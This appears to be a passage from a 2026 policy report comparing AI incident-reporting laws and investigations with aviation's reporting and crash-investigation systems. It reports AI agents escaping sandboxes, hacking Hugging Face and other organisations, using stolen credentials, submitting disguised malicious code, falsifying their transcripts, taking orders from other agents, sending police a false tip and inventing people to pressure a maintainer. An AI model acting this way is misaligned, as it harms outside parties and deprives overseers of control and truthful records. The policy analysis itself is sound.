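ASRS clearly helps find problems beyond the kind that caused the 1974 crash. It has received about two million reports, and in recent years roughly 100,000 a year, covering fatigue, maintenance, confusing airport layouts, drones and many other subjects unrelated to that crash. *Information Transfer Problems in the Aviation System* (1981), by Charles Billings and E. S. Cheaney, examined the 28,000 reports from the first five years and found that more than 70% involved a problem in passing information from one person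 to another. The misread clearance at Dulles belonged to this very large class of failures, whose size nobody could have measured from one crash.

The effect of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) on accidents is hard to establish. Flying has become far safer since the system began in 1976, but airlines have also adopted ground-warning devices, collision-avoidance systems, better simulators and teamwork training in that time. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI, aviation owes much of its safety record to the study of past accidents and incidents. That is plausible for such study as a whole, but nobody can say how much of the improvement is due to ASRS. The reports can't even show how common a problem is, because filing is voluntary and pilots have the most reason to file when a controller has already noticed their mistake.

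Reports also don't prevent accidents unless someone acts on them. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Federal investigators then examined data that had been available to the FAA before the collision. They counted 15,214 occasions in a little over three years on which helicopters and airliners had flown close together near the airport, including 85 on which they had come very close.

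After 2000, health services in several countries copied aviation's incident reporting schemes, and England's national system was soon collecting well over a million reports a year. Carl Macrae, who studies safety in both industries, argued in *The problem with incident reporting* (2016) that hospitals treated a large number of reports as an achievement, while too few people had the time or authority to investigate them and make changes. Collection was also incomplete. US government inspectors found in 2012 that hospitals' reporting systems had captured only about 14% of the events in which care harmed Medicare patients, mostly because staff did not consider the other events reportable.

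A reporting scheme depends on what people count as an incident and on what happens after they report it. The first problem with the AI laws was defining an incident.

### Four kinds of critical safety incident

California was the first American state to oblige frontier developers to report incidents. Its law, SB 53, which appears in full in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), took effect in January 2026 and applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 followed. All three use the same definition of a critical safety incident, which has four categories:

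- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- Harm results from a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage. The model must do so by helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by evading control.
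- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and only if it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

In California, a developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The report needs to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the company was using the model internally. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million faces a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027,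 allows 72 hours and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Legislators had considered wider definitions. A 2025 California State Assembly committee analysis records amendments that limited some categories to incidents that caused harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. New York's bill originally covered events that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI safety law beats New York’s to finish line* reports that, according to a spokesman for the bill's sponsor, this could include events that had not yet led to harm. New York later adopted California's narrower wording.

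### Why the Hugging Face breach fell outside

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concludes that the law arguably did not require OpenAI to report that its agents had hacked another company. Under the law's definition, only the deception category could apply, because nobody had died or been injured and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion. That category has several elements, and an incident must satisfy all of them.

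It is unclear whether the agents deceived their developer. They got around their restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen information, which might qualify. But they might also have been using every available means to solve the task, and in July the public did not know whether they had tried to hide what they did. In August, Wijk and colleagues published evidence that some agents had falsified their transcripts, which strengthens the case for deception. OpenAI's lawyers could still reply that the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, which is not obviously part of the company's "controls or monitoring".

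The exception for evaluations is also disputed. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* read it as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read it more narrowly, because OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking inside a closed environment, not deception or an attack on a real company. The wording favours their reading, because it exempts only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", which refers to deception.

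The increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest element to satisfy. An unsupervised cyberattack is on the law's list of conduct, but the law also requires a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. This breach was far from causing losses on that scale.

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported his testimony and noted that SB 53 had not covered the escapes that Anthropic and Meta disclosed that summer either. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes SB 1047, his earlier and tougher bill, would have covered the breach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed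 that bill in 2024.

Arnold and Llerena point out a deeper flaw in SB 53. It effectively requires a developer to determine that an event involved deception or a greater risk of catastrophe before the developer has a duty to report it. A company often can't tell until somebody has investigated the event, and the purpose of a report is to start that investigation.

A process-level reform can target particular harms through its trigger, the rule that decides which events it applies to. California's SB 53 changes who hears about failures, and its reporting procedures are not specific to weapons or cyberattacks, but its trigger limits it mostly to disasters that the authorities would hear about anyway. ASRS covers almost the opposite set of events, since it accepts reports of anything that worries the reporter and excludes accidents and crimes from its immunity. Even aviation's compulsory rules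 are broader than California's. American aircraft operators must immediately notify federal investigators of certain serious incidents, including in-flight fires and flight control failures, whether or not anyone is hurt.

The law's drafters did expect some problems inside the companies. The report form covers internal use, and large developers must regularly send the state summaries of its risks. But the law's opening findings describe incident reporting as a way to monitor AI's effects after deployment, which was a common assumption at the time. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), which classes frontier AI with aviation and nuclear power as a "security-critical" sector, also proposed a regime for incidents after deployment. However, the agents that attacked Hugging Face included one built on a model that OpenAI had not released.

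### What California has changed so far

OpenAI opposed Wiener's first bill and did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it. In August 2026 it asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wanted the law to cover conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

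That trigger would have covered the Hugging Face breach, and the word "could" would have included some near misses. But it follows the July incident very closely, and it would not cover the agents that reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, because they compromised nothing confidential.

Newsom's executive order of 18 September used broader wording, asking state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the resulting recommendations to expand incident reporting, set baseline safety standards and give the state power to order a shutdown in an emergency.

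None of this has yet changed the definition of a critical safety incident. On 1 December, Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations and that he would issue another order to help agencies prepare for them. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised "full incident reporting". Congress could also change the law. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill of July 2026 that combines incident reporting and independent audits with a limited override of state law.

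### The European and federal rules

The European Union's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for the initial report, ranging from two days for infrastructure disruption to 15 days for some other harms. The code also calls for follow-up reports, which California does not.

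The EU's categories are broader than California's, and a single serious injury or a large loss of property can make an incident reportable. OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the think tank GovAI. But the EU's definition still depends on harm, so most near misses fall outside it.

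American federal agencies define incidents differently. In October 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued voluntary guidance for companies that train and test advanced agents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the guidance's central idea, the control incident. An agent causes one when it does something significant that nobody told it to do and thereby undermines the rules or safeguards meant to keep it within its task or under human oversight. Such an event counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. It does not count if an outsider caused the behaviour, for example by planting hostile instructions in a document the agent read.

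The guidance also defines a control near miss, an event that stopped short of an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Companies can share both incidents and near misses with the three agencies. After a control incident, the guidance calls for a company to preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, look for the root cause, write up the findings and strengthen its controls before restarting the system. It also calls for logs that are hard to tamper with.

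| Scheme | What sets off a report | Does it require harm? | Deadline | Consequence of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Anything the reporter thinks affects safety | No | Ten days, to qualify for immunity | Loss of immunity |
| California | Four categories of critical safety incident | In three of the four | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Up to $1 million |
| New York, from 2027 | The same four categories | In three of the four | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
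| EU | Serious incidents | Yes | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US federal guidance | Control incidents and near misses | No | None that binds | None |

The federal definition is the only one of the four AI triggers that clearly covers the Hugging Face breach, and it doesn't depend on deception or the size of the damage. It would probably also have covered the first sighting of a message board, in late May, about six weeks before the attack. United's narrow escape also came about six weeks before the loss of Flight 514.

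The comparison is rather unflattering to OpenAI. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach another company. OpenAI's warning did not reach even its own leaders who were handling the July alert. A duty to inform a federal agency might have forced someone to write down the May sighting and report it to their superiors, though it would not have guaranteed that anyone stopped the tests. The guidance creates no such duty. The White House's AI task force has said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it has put an official in charge of designing a disclosure process.

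### Event, detection and report

The incidents Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 show how much can go wrong before a reporting deadline begins. In one, Anthropic had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete applications there in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the matter to the government.

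In the other incident, a model sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police. According to Hoefer, the model sent the tip in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the company told the police in early October. The police complained that it took roughly two months to detect and report the incident.

Detection accounted for at least seven weeks of that delay, and notification for perhaps one or two. California's 15-day deadline runs from when a developer discovers an incident, so Anthropic might have met it even if the law had covered the tip. Detection also accounted for most of the delay in the Hugging Face breach, where OpenAI took about a week to learn that its own agents were responsible and announced it the next day.

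A shorter reporting deadline would therefore have done little in either case. It could even do harm if it discouraged companies from looking for incidents, because the deadline only starts to run once a company discovers one. Arnold and Llerena warn of a similar effect where a duty to report arises only from a company's own risk assessments. Unless the law also sets a minimum standard for those assessments, a company can avoid reporting by doing fewer of them or doing them badly.

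People affected by an incident may notice it sooner, as Hugging Face did, but they need to know whom to tell. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a confidential portal that accepts reports from the public as well as from developers. But a police officer who receives a false tip has no obvious reason to suspect that an AI model sent it, and is even less likely to know which company runs the model.

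### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's brief appeared in September, before the federal guidance and Anthropic's disclosures. It recommends that lawmakers:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
2. include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
4. require more reliable ways of tracing an agent's actions to its operator;
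5. specify which data developers must preserve;
6. test safe harbours, which are legal promises that a candid report will not be used to punish the person or company that made it;
7. require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and spread the lessons across the industry.

The first two would fix the trigger. The fourth addresses the police officer's problem and might have let OpenAI recognise its own attack sooner. Preserving data matters more in AI than it did at NASA, because an ASRS report depends on a person's memory and honesty, while the record of an AI incident consists largely of logs. But requiring a company to keep its logs does little good unless the logs are out of reach of agents like those that falsified their transcripts in July.

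Near-miss reporting can produce too many reports to be useful, a risk that Macrae described in hospitals. A regulator that received a report for every uninstructed act would learn very little. Arnold and Llerena propose a more selective test, based on whether the information would change what the government or the public believes about the risks. They would let companies combine minor events into periodic, anonymised reports, and let officials narrow or widen the categories as some kinds of event become familiar. Language models could also sort the reports, which was hardly an option for the hospitals Macrae studied.

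The seventh recommendation addresses the largest gap in California's law. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review developers' reports, but not to order a remedy or warn other companies. From January 2027, the office must produce an anonymised, aggregated annual summary for the legislature and the governor. An incident from February might not appear in it for most of a year, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. NASA, by contrast, sends out an alert about a misleading chart while the chart is still in use.

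Faster channels exist. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among leading developers to share vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but reports that the details of how they use it are unclear. Three companies disclosed similar escapes from their test environments in the summer of 2026, which suggests that companies can learn from each other about isolation and monitoring, even when lessons about a particular model do not carry over.

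### Lawsuits and safe harbours

A company's lawyers are likely to object to candid reporting because it gives evidence to the company's opponents. A useful report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, and Hoefer observes that this information would be just as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor. California sued OpenAI less than three months after the company published its technical report on the breach. Whether or not the report helped the state's case, the lawsuit gave other companies a reason to publish less.

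The risk of a lawsuit can give a company a financial reason not to file a candid report. Suppose, for illustration, that filing one raises the company's chance of losing a $200 million lawsuit by two percentage points. The report would then cost the company $4 million on average. California's maximum penalty for failing to file it is $1 million, which the company pays only if someone finds out.

One remedy for underreporting is a much larger penalty, but penalties work best when a regulator can discover what a company has left out, and companies can easily leave out near misses inside a laboratory. The other is to reduce what companies stand to lose by reporting. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes safe harbours against legal liability arising from participation in a reporting scheme. It also suggests a kind of bond, in which developers pay money in advance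 and get it back gradually as they take part in good faith.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is weaker evidence for giving AI companies immunity when they report incidents than advocates tend to assume. ASRS protects individuals from losing their licences, but it has never protected airlines from being sued by passengers. In AI, the reporter is usually the company, which may mainly fear lawsuits from the people it has harmed. Immunity from those lawsuits would remove both those people's right to compensation and one of the company's reasons to be careful.

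A narrower promise could protect the incident report but not the underlying facts. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 does this for American health care. When a hospital prepares an analysis of an error for a recognised safety organisation, the analysis is generally privileged, so a plaintiff can't obtain it for use in court, but the patient's medical records remain available. The equivalent for AI would shield a developer's candid account of its mistakes but not the logs, alerts and messages that existed before anyone wrote it. Plaintiffs could still sue the company, but they couldn't use that account as evidence.

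The limits of ASRS's immunity are also worth copying. The immunity does not cover deliberate violations, so legislators would have to decide how to classify decisions like OpenAI's in June to let the tests continue after an alert. Such a decision could be an honest mistake that a safe harbour should encourage people to admit, or a deliberate choice for which the company should be held fully accountable.

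SB 53 gives incident reports some confidentiality by exempting them from the state's public records law, but it contains no guarantee about how the state itself may use them. The attorney general, who alone can sue for penalties under the law, may also handle the reports and pass them to other agencies. California has thus repeated the FAA's 1975 mistake of letting the enforcer receive the reports. A recipient with no power to punish would be fairly easy to create, but it would need staff who understood the reports and a way to make somebody act on them.

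GovAI's suggestion of a pilot seems about right. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examined nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries. It treats mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels as separate design choices, so a state could combine them. Developers might have to report serious incidents without immunity, while a neutral body collected voluntary reports of near misses under a limited safe harbour. Aviation has divided reporting roughly this way since 1976.

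### Whether the failures stay survivable

Near-miss reporting helps only if a near miss comes before the disaster and somebody reports it. Suppose that each serious failure has a probability *q* of being a catastrophe and is otherwise a near miss, and that people report a fraction *r* of near misses. Unreported near misses can be ignored, since nobody learns from them. The chance that at least one report arrives before the first catastrophe is then

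*r*(1 − *q*) / [*r*(1 − *q*) + *q*]

| Chance that a failure is catastrophic (*q*) | 14% of near misses reported | 50% reported | All reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 93% | 98% | 99% |
| 10% | 56% | 82% | 90% |
| 50% | 12% | 33% | 50% |

If catastrophes are rare, even a reporting scheme that misses as many incidents as the hospitals' does will probably produce a warning before one occurs, but if half of all serious failures are catastrophic, perfect reporting will produce one only half the time. These figures are optimistic because they count a single report as a useful warning, and it took far more than one to get attention in Washington's airspace.

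Nobody knows *q* for AI. California alleges at least 80 escapes at OpenAI, none of them catastrophic. If those were independent trials with a constant risk, *q* would be below about 4% with 95% confidence. But many of the escapes may have had the same cause, and the risk could rise as developers build more capable models and give them access to more important systems. In aviation, by contrast, the consequences of flying into a mountain have not changed since 1974, so the lessons of small errors still apply.

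The reporting rate could also fall for reasons that no law can fix. July's agents left written plans, but a model that was better at hiding what it did would leave fewer visible near misses. If the same abilities made its failures more dangerous, *r* would fall while *q* rose, which is the worst change in the table.

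## Independent investigation and the air-crash model

An incident report can alert a regulator to a failure, but the people who file it often don't know what caused it. In US civil aviation, a separate federal agency of about 400 people, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), is responsible for finding the cause. It also investigates the worst accidents on railways, roads, pipelines and water. People who want an independent investigator for AI usually have the NTSB in mind.

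### How the board investigates a crash

Congress created the National Transportation Safety Board in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation, which also contained the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). This was awkward because an honest account of a crash often includes a mistake by the FAA, which certifies aircraft, licenses pilots and runs air traffic control. In 1974 Congress made the board a separate agency. The president appoints its five members with the Senate's consent, and no more than three can belong to the same party.

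After a major crash, the board sends a team to the site within hours. The investigators have a legal right to enter the site, take the wreckage and the flight recorders, inspect company records and test parts. If anyone refuses to hand over evidence or to testify, the board can issue a subpoena.

The NTSB can't employ a specialist in every engine and cockpit, so the airline, the manufacturers and the pilots' union lend engineers and pilots to working groups, each led by an NTSB investigator. The FAA has a right to take part, while lawyers and insurers are excluded. These outside parties see the facts as they emerge and can propose conclusions, but the board's staff write the analysis and board members vote on it in public.

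The board votes to determine the probable cause, which is its best explanation of the accident and not a ruling on legal fault. Federal law keeps the board's final report out of lawsuits for damages, although plaintiffs can use the factual material that investigators collect. The board then sends recommendations to whoever could prevent a similar accident. The FAA must reply in writing within 90 days, but neither it nor any other recipient has to comply.

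Companies under investigation could use the experts they lend to the board to steer the investigation. In *Safety in the Skies* (2000), a review the board requested from the research institute RAND, Cynthia Lebow and colleagues warned that manufacturers and airlines facing huge lawsuits had reasons to do this. They wanted the board to draw more on independent experts, but it still relies heavily on the parties, who know the aircraft best.

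### Lessons that outlast the crash

Some of the board's findings have been useful well beyond the accidents it investigated. In December 1978 a United Airlines captain circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while dealing with a landing-gear problem. His crew knew that fuel was running low but did not press him hard enough to land. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing 10 people.

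A better fuel warning would have been a mechanism-level fix. The board's most influential recommendation was instead that airlines train captains to listen to their crews and junior crew members to speak up. United introduced this kind of training in 1981. Eight years later, an engine on United Flight 232 broke apart and disabled all the hydraulic systems that moved the aircraft's control surfaces. Four pilots worked out how to steer with the two remaining engines and reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, where 184 of the 296 people on board survived the crash landing. The captain, Al Haynes, gave the training much of the credit.

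The 1989 failure was mechanically unrelated to the one in 1978, so this is a good example of a reform that generalised. NASA researchers were reaching similar conclusions about cockpit teamwork at the time, so the board deserves only part of the credit. But the board's procedures allowed it to follow the evidence from a landing-gear problem to the way a captain treated his crew.

### When the regulator disagrees

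The National Transportation Safety Board cannot make anyone follow its recommendations. In 1972 a cargo door blew off an American Airlines DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario, and the crew managed to land. The board recommended changes to the door's lock and to the cabin floor. The FAA accepted the manufacturer's promise to fix the door voluntarily instead of ordering the changes. In March 1974 a door of the same kind came off a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

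The 2025 collision near Reagan National Airport led to a similar dispute. In January 2026 the NTSB found that the FAA had let helicopters fly close to the airport without adequate separation, and had not acted on its own data or on earlier recommendations to move them. It sent the FAA 33 recommendations, and in September it judged 11 of the responses "unacceptable", as Shepardson reported in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are 'unacceptable'* (2026). The NTSB uses that label when an agency rejects a recommendation, offers an inadequate substitute or takes too long.

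One of the 11 disputes is about ADS-B In, a system that shows pilots the positions that nearby aircraft broadcast. According to the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, it could have alerted the airliner's pilots 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before. The FAA's head said in July that the agency could act without Congress but would prefer direction from it. The Senate had unanimously passed one bill, but it fell one vote short of the two-thirds majority it needed in the House. The House passed a different bill 396 to 10, but neither bill was law by mid-September.

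The board's record over the decades is better than this case suggests. It reports that recipients have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations. It relies mainly on publicity to get them adopted. In this case, the FAA had to explain itself in writing, and victims' families could quote the board's verdict to Congress.

Many other countries don't publish a final report. Investigators publish one for only about half of the accidents they examine under international rules, according to Claims Journal's *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* (2026). The usual explanation is a shortage of qualified staff, though some governments also avoid publishing when they suspect a pilot crashed on purpose.

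### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has already tried to apply the crash-board model to computer security. In 2022 the Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, whose part-time members were senior officials and security experts from private companies. It published three reviews. The best known, from 2024, examined how hackers linked to China had used a stolen Microsoft key to read email at 22 organisations, including the account of the US commerce secretary.

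The review concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. The board also got Microsoft to correct an inaccurate public explanation of how the hackers obtained the key. Microsoft had given that explanation, as a probable one, in September 2023. By November it had admitted to the board that the explanation was inaccurate, but it did not publish a correction until the following March, after repeated questions from the board.

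In May 2024 Microsoft tied part of its senior executives' pay to security, and in June its president told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every failing the review identified. The review was only one reason for the change, because a separate breach by Russian hackers had added to the pressure. The review's criticism of the company's culture applied to far more than stolen keys.

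The board had no power to compel evidence. Microsoft cooperated, but another company could have declined. The presidential order that created the board made the SolarWinds breach, a huge Russian espionage campaign, its first subject, but the board never reviewed it. In January 2025, within days of President Trump's inauguration, the department dismissed all the board's members, along with those of its other advisory committees. The dismissals stopped the board's investigation of how Chinese hackers got into American telephone networks.

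### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face breach by METR and Redwood Research is the closest thing to a crash investigation that AI has had. The three investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July and started at its offices that evening, expecting to stay for two days. OpenAI invited them back for two more short visits in August, for a total of six days, and they published their findings on 26 August.

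OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they concealed it, whether they collaborated, and whether the test itself had contributed, which OpenAI had asked to include. Everything else was out of scope, including how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, whether the safeguards worked, and how agents compromised OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

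Staff let the tests continue after the alert of 27 June. The alert fell within the period under investigation, but the investigation's questions did not cover it. An NTSB team would have treated the decision to continue as central. Wijk and colleagues could explain the agents' conduct but not the company's.

The investigators could describe the general terms of the arrangement, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. It limited them to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and commented on structure, emphasis and tone. In return, the investigators could state whether anything important was missing. They reported that, apart from the gaps they had marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR took no fee but accepted computing credits, and the team used about $400,000 worth.

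Even on these terms, the investigators changed the public understanding of the attack. OpenAI first said in July that its agents broke in to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The investigators had an AI model sort the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. For about 60, the main motive was to understand or obtain the scorer, and for about 30, to find solutions or other agents' transcripts. The investigators didn't have time to check this sorting carefully, and the two motives overlap. The correction still matters in practice, because a company that thinks its agents are stealing answers will guard the answers, which these agents already had.

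The team's biggest difficulty was the volume of evidence, which included about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. If the average was only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, one transcript would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute, and all of them would take one person more than 30 working years.

The investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attacking agents. Sol overlooked a large amount of data while preparing one chart, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second copy of Sol to review the episode, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh, since the other agents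 had approved the plan. The investigators found no sign that Sol was lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

Critics objected that OpenAI had chosen the period, restricted the questions and controlled the quotations, and that investigators who need to be invited back for the next incident are not independent. The investigators partly agree, writing that METR's work depends on good relations with companies and that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. These concerns influenced their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions.

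That candid admission supports the critics, but OpenAI did respond well when the investigators found gaps. Its staff had first given them about 285 transcripts, picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After a draft of the report described the set as incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 chosen by a simpler and broader rule. The investigators then traced a random sample of 100 messages back to their senders and estimated that they now had a little over 90% of the relevant activity on the main message board.

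### What METR wanted, and what Anthropic offered

METR published a more ambitious plan the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. In the plan, METR called on AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. METR had already counted 44 incidents at four companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

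According to The Decoder, METR wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For the deepest investigations it suggested ablation, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see whether the behaviour disappears. The work could take weeks or months. At OpenAI, the team got transcripts and spoke with nine researchers, but could not run the main model.

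*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) explains why investigators need broad access to evidence. It divides the causes of an incident into system factors, such as training data and the software around the model; contextual factors, such as the task and the tools; and cognitive errors, in which the agent misunderstands something or decides badly. Each kind requires different evidence. An activity log may reveal a misunderstanding, but tracing it back to training requires documents and access that only the developer has.

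The Hugging Face breach had causes of all three kinds. A researcher at OpenAI suggested that training in teamwork had made the agents willing to take orders from one another, which would be a system factor. The impossible tasks were a contextual factor, and the mistaken belief that the scorer would read the transcripts was a cognitive error. The conduct of the staff who let the run continue doesn't obviously fit any of the three categories. The Cyber Safety Review Board was good at investigating staff conduct, so an AI board would need both kinds of expertise.

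METR's later agreement with Anthropic is considerably better. It covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic has granted wide access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and its employees may share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can agree to extend it.

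The arrangement proved useful before METR had investigated anything, because the prospect of an outsider reading its records led Anthropic to look through them again. Anthropic had disclosed three incidents in July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling material for METR, its staff found a batch of transcripts that the search had missed. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January, which nobody outside the company had asked about. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

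### An investigator examines itself

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has investigated an incident in its own testing. On 28 July 2026, its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and stopped the tests within an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* reports 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the worst case, the model tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

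AISI acknowledged that it had contributed to this by deliberately giving the agents internet access and not reconsidering that decision quickly enough as models improved. It also had no live monitoring designed for the test, and errors in some of the instructions led agents to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access case by case.

The second stage of the inquiry examined the model. AISI published it in October, with a fuller report in November. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) describes 100 simulated hacking challenges that test whether a model will attack the software supply of people unconnected to the task. AISI also replayed the original incident and found that telling Mythos 5 its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often.

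AISI therefore turned one incident into a test that others can use on future models, which is a good result for an investigation. But it was judging its own conduct as well as the model's, and an institution in that position may examine the model's conduct more closely than its own. It has said it intends to have METR conduct an independent review.

The separate inquiries also found a common cause that no single organisation was well placed to see. About 30% to 40% of the programs in OpenAI's test could not be broken into by the permitted route, and AISI's faulty instructions made some of its tasks look impossible too. Anthropic acknowledged that it had never tested how its models behave in a hacking exercise that has no solution within its scope and gives mixed signals about whether it is real. An investigator with access to all three could have identified broken hacking tasks as an industry-wide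 hazard and asked test writers to check their tasks.

### Lessons and liability

Other investigators want to know who broke the law. California's lawsuit alleges that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of OpenAI's inadequate safeguards. The Federal Trade Commission has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026), and Axios later reported that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, perhaps before the end of the month. House Democrats also plan inquiries (Johnson, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, 2026), while Republicans complain that federal agencies aren't enforcing existing laws.

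These investigations have powers that METR lacks. The trade commission can demand documents that a company would rather keep private, and a court can order a company to change its conduct, which the NTSB has never been able to do. The investigators are also more likely to ask what managers knew. But everyone they question has a reason to say as little as possible.

Criminal and safety investigations can interfere with each other. After TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island in 1996, killing 230 people, the FBI suspected a bomb or a missile and opened a criminal investigation. Federal prosecutors told the NTSB not to interview the eyewitnesses, and months passed before NTSB investigators received even edited summaries of what the witnesses had told the FBI. The explosion turned out to be an accident, which the board eventually attributed to fuel vapour igniting in a tank, probably because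 of an electrical fault.

Safety investigations can also interfere with legal proceedings. Engineers who dismantle a part to learn why it failed may destroy evidence that a court needs, and promising a witness confidentiality can make a later prosecution harder.

The fear of lawsuits that discourages candid reports also affects investigations. A court could probably order METR or OpenAI to produce the private version of the Hugging Face report, which has a longer set of excerpts. A company that expects such an order may invite fewer investigators or show them less.

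In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board can compel evidence, and its conclusions, but not the underlying facts, are kept out of lawsuits for damages. This reduces the conflict between learning from accidents and assigning liability for them. In AI, the power to compel evidence belongs to state and federal enforcers, who are looking for violations. METR investigates to learn lessons, but it sees only what companies agree to show it.

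### Proposals for an AI investigation board

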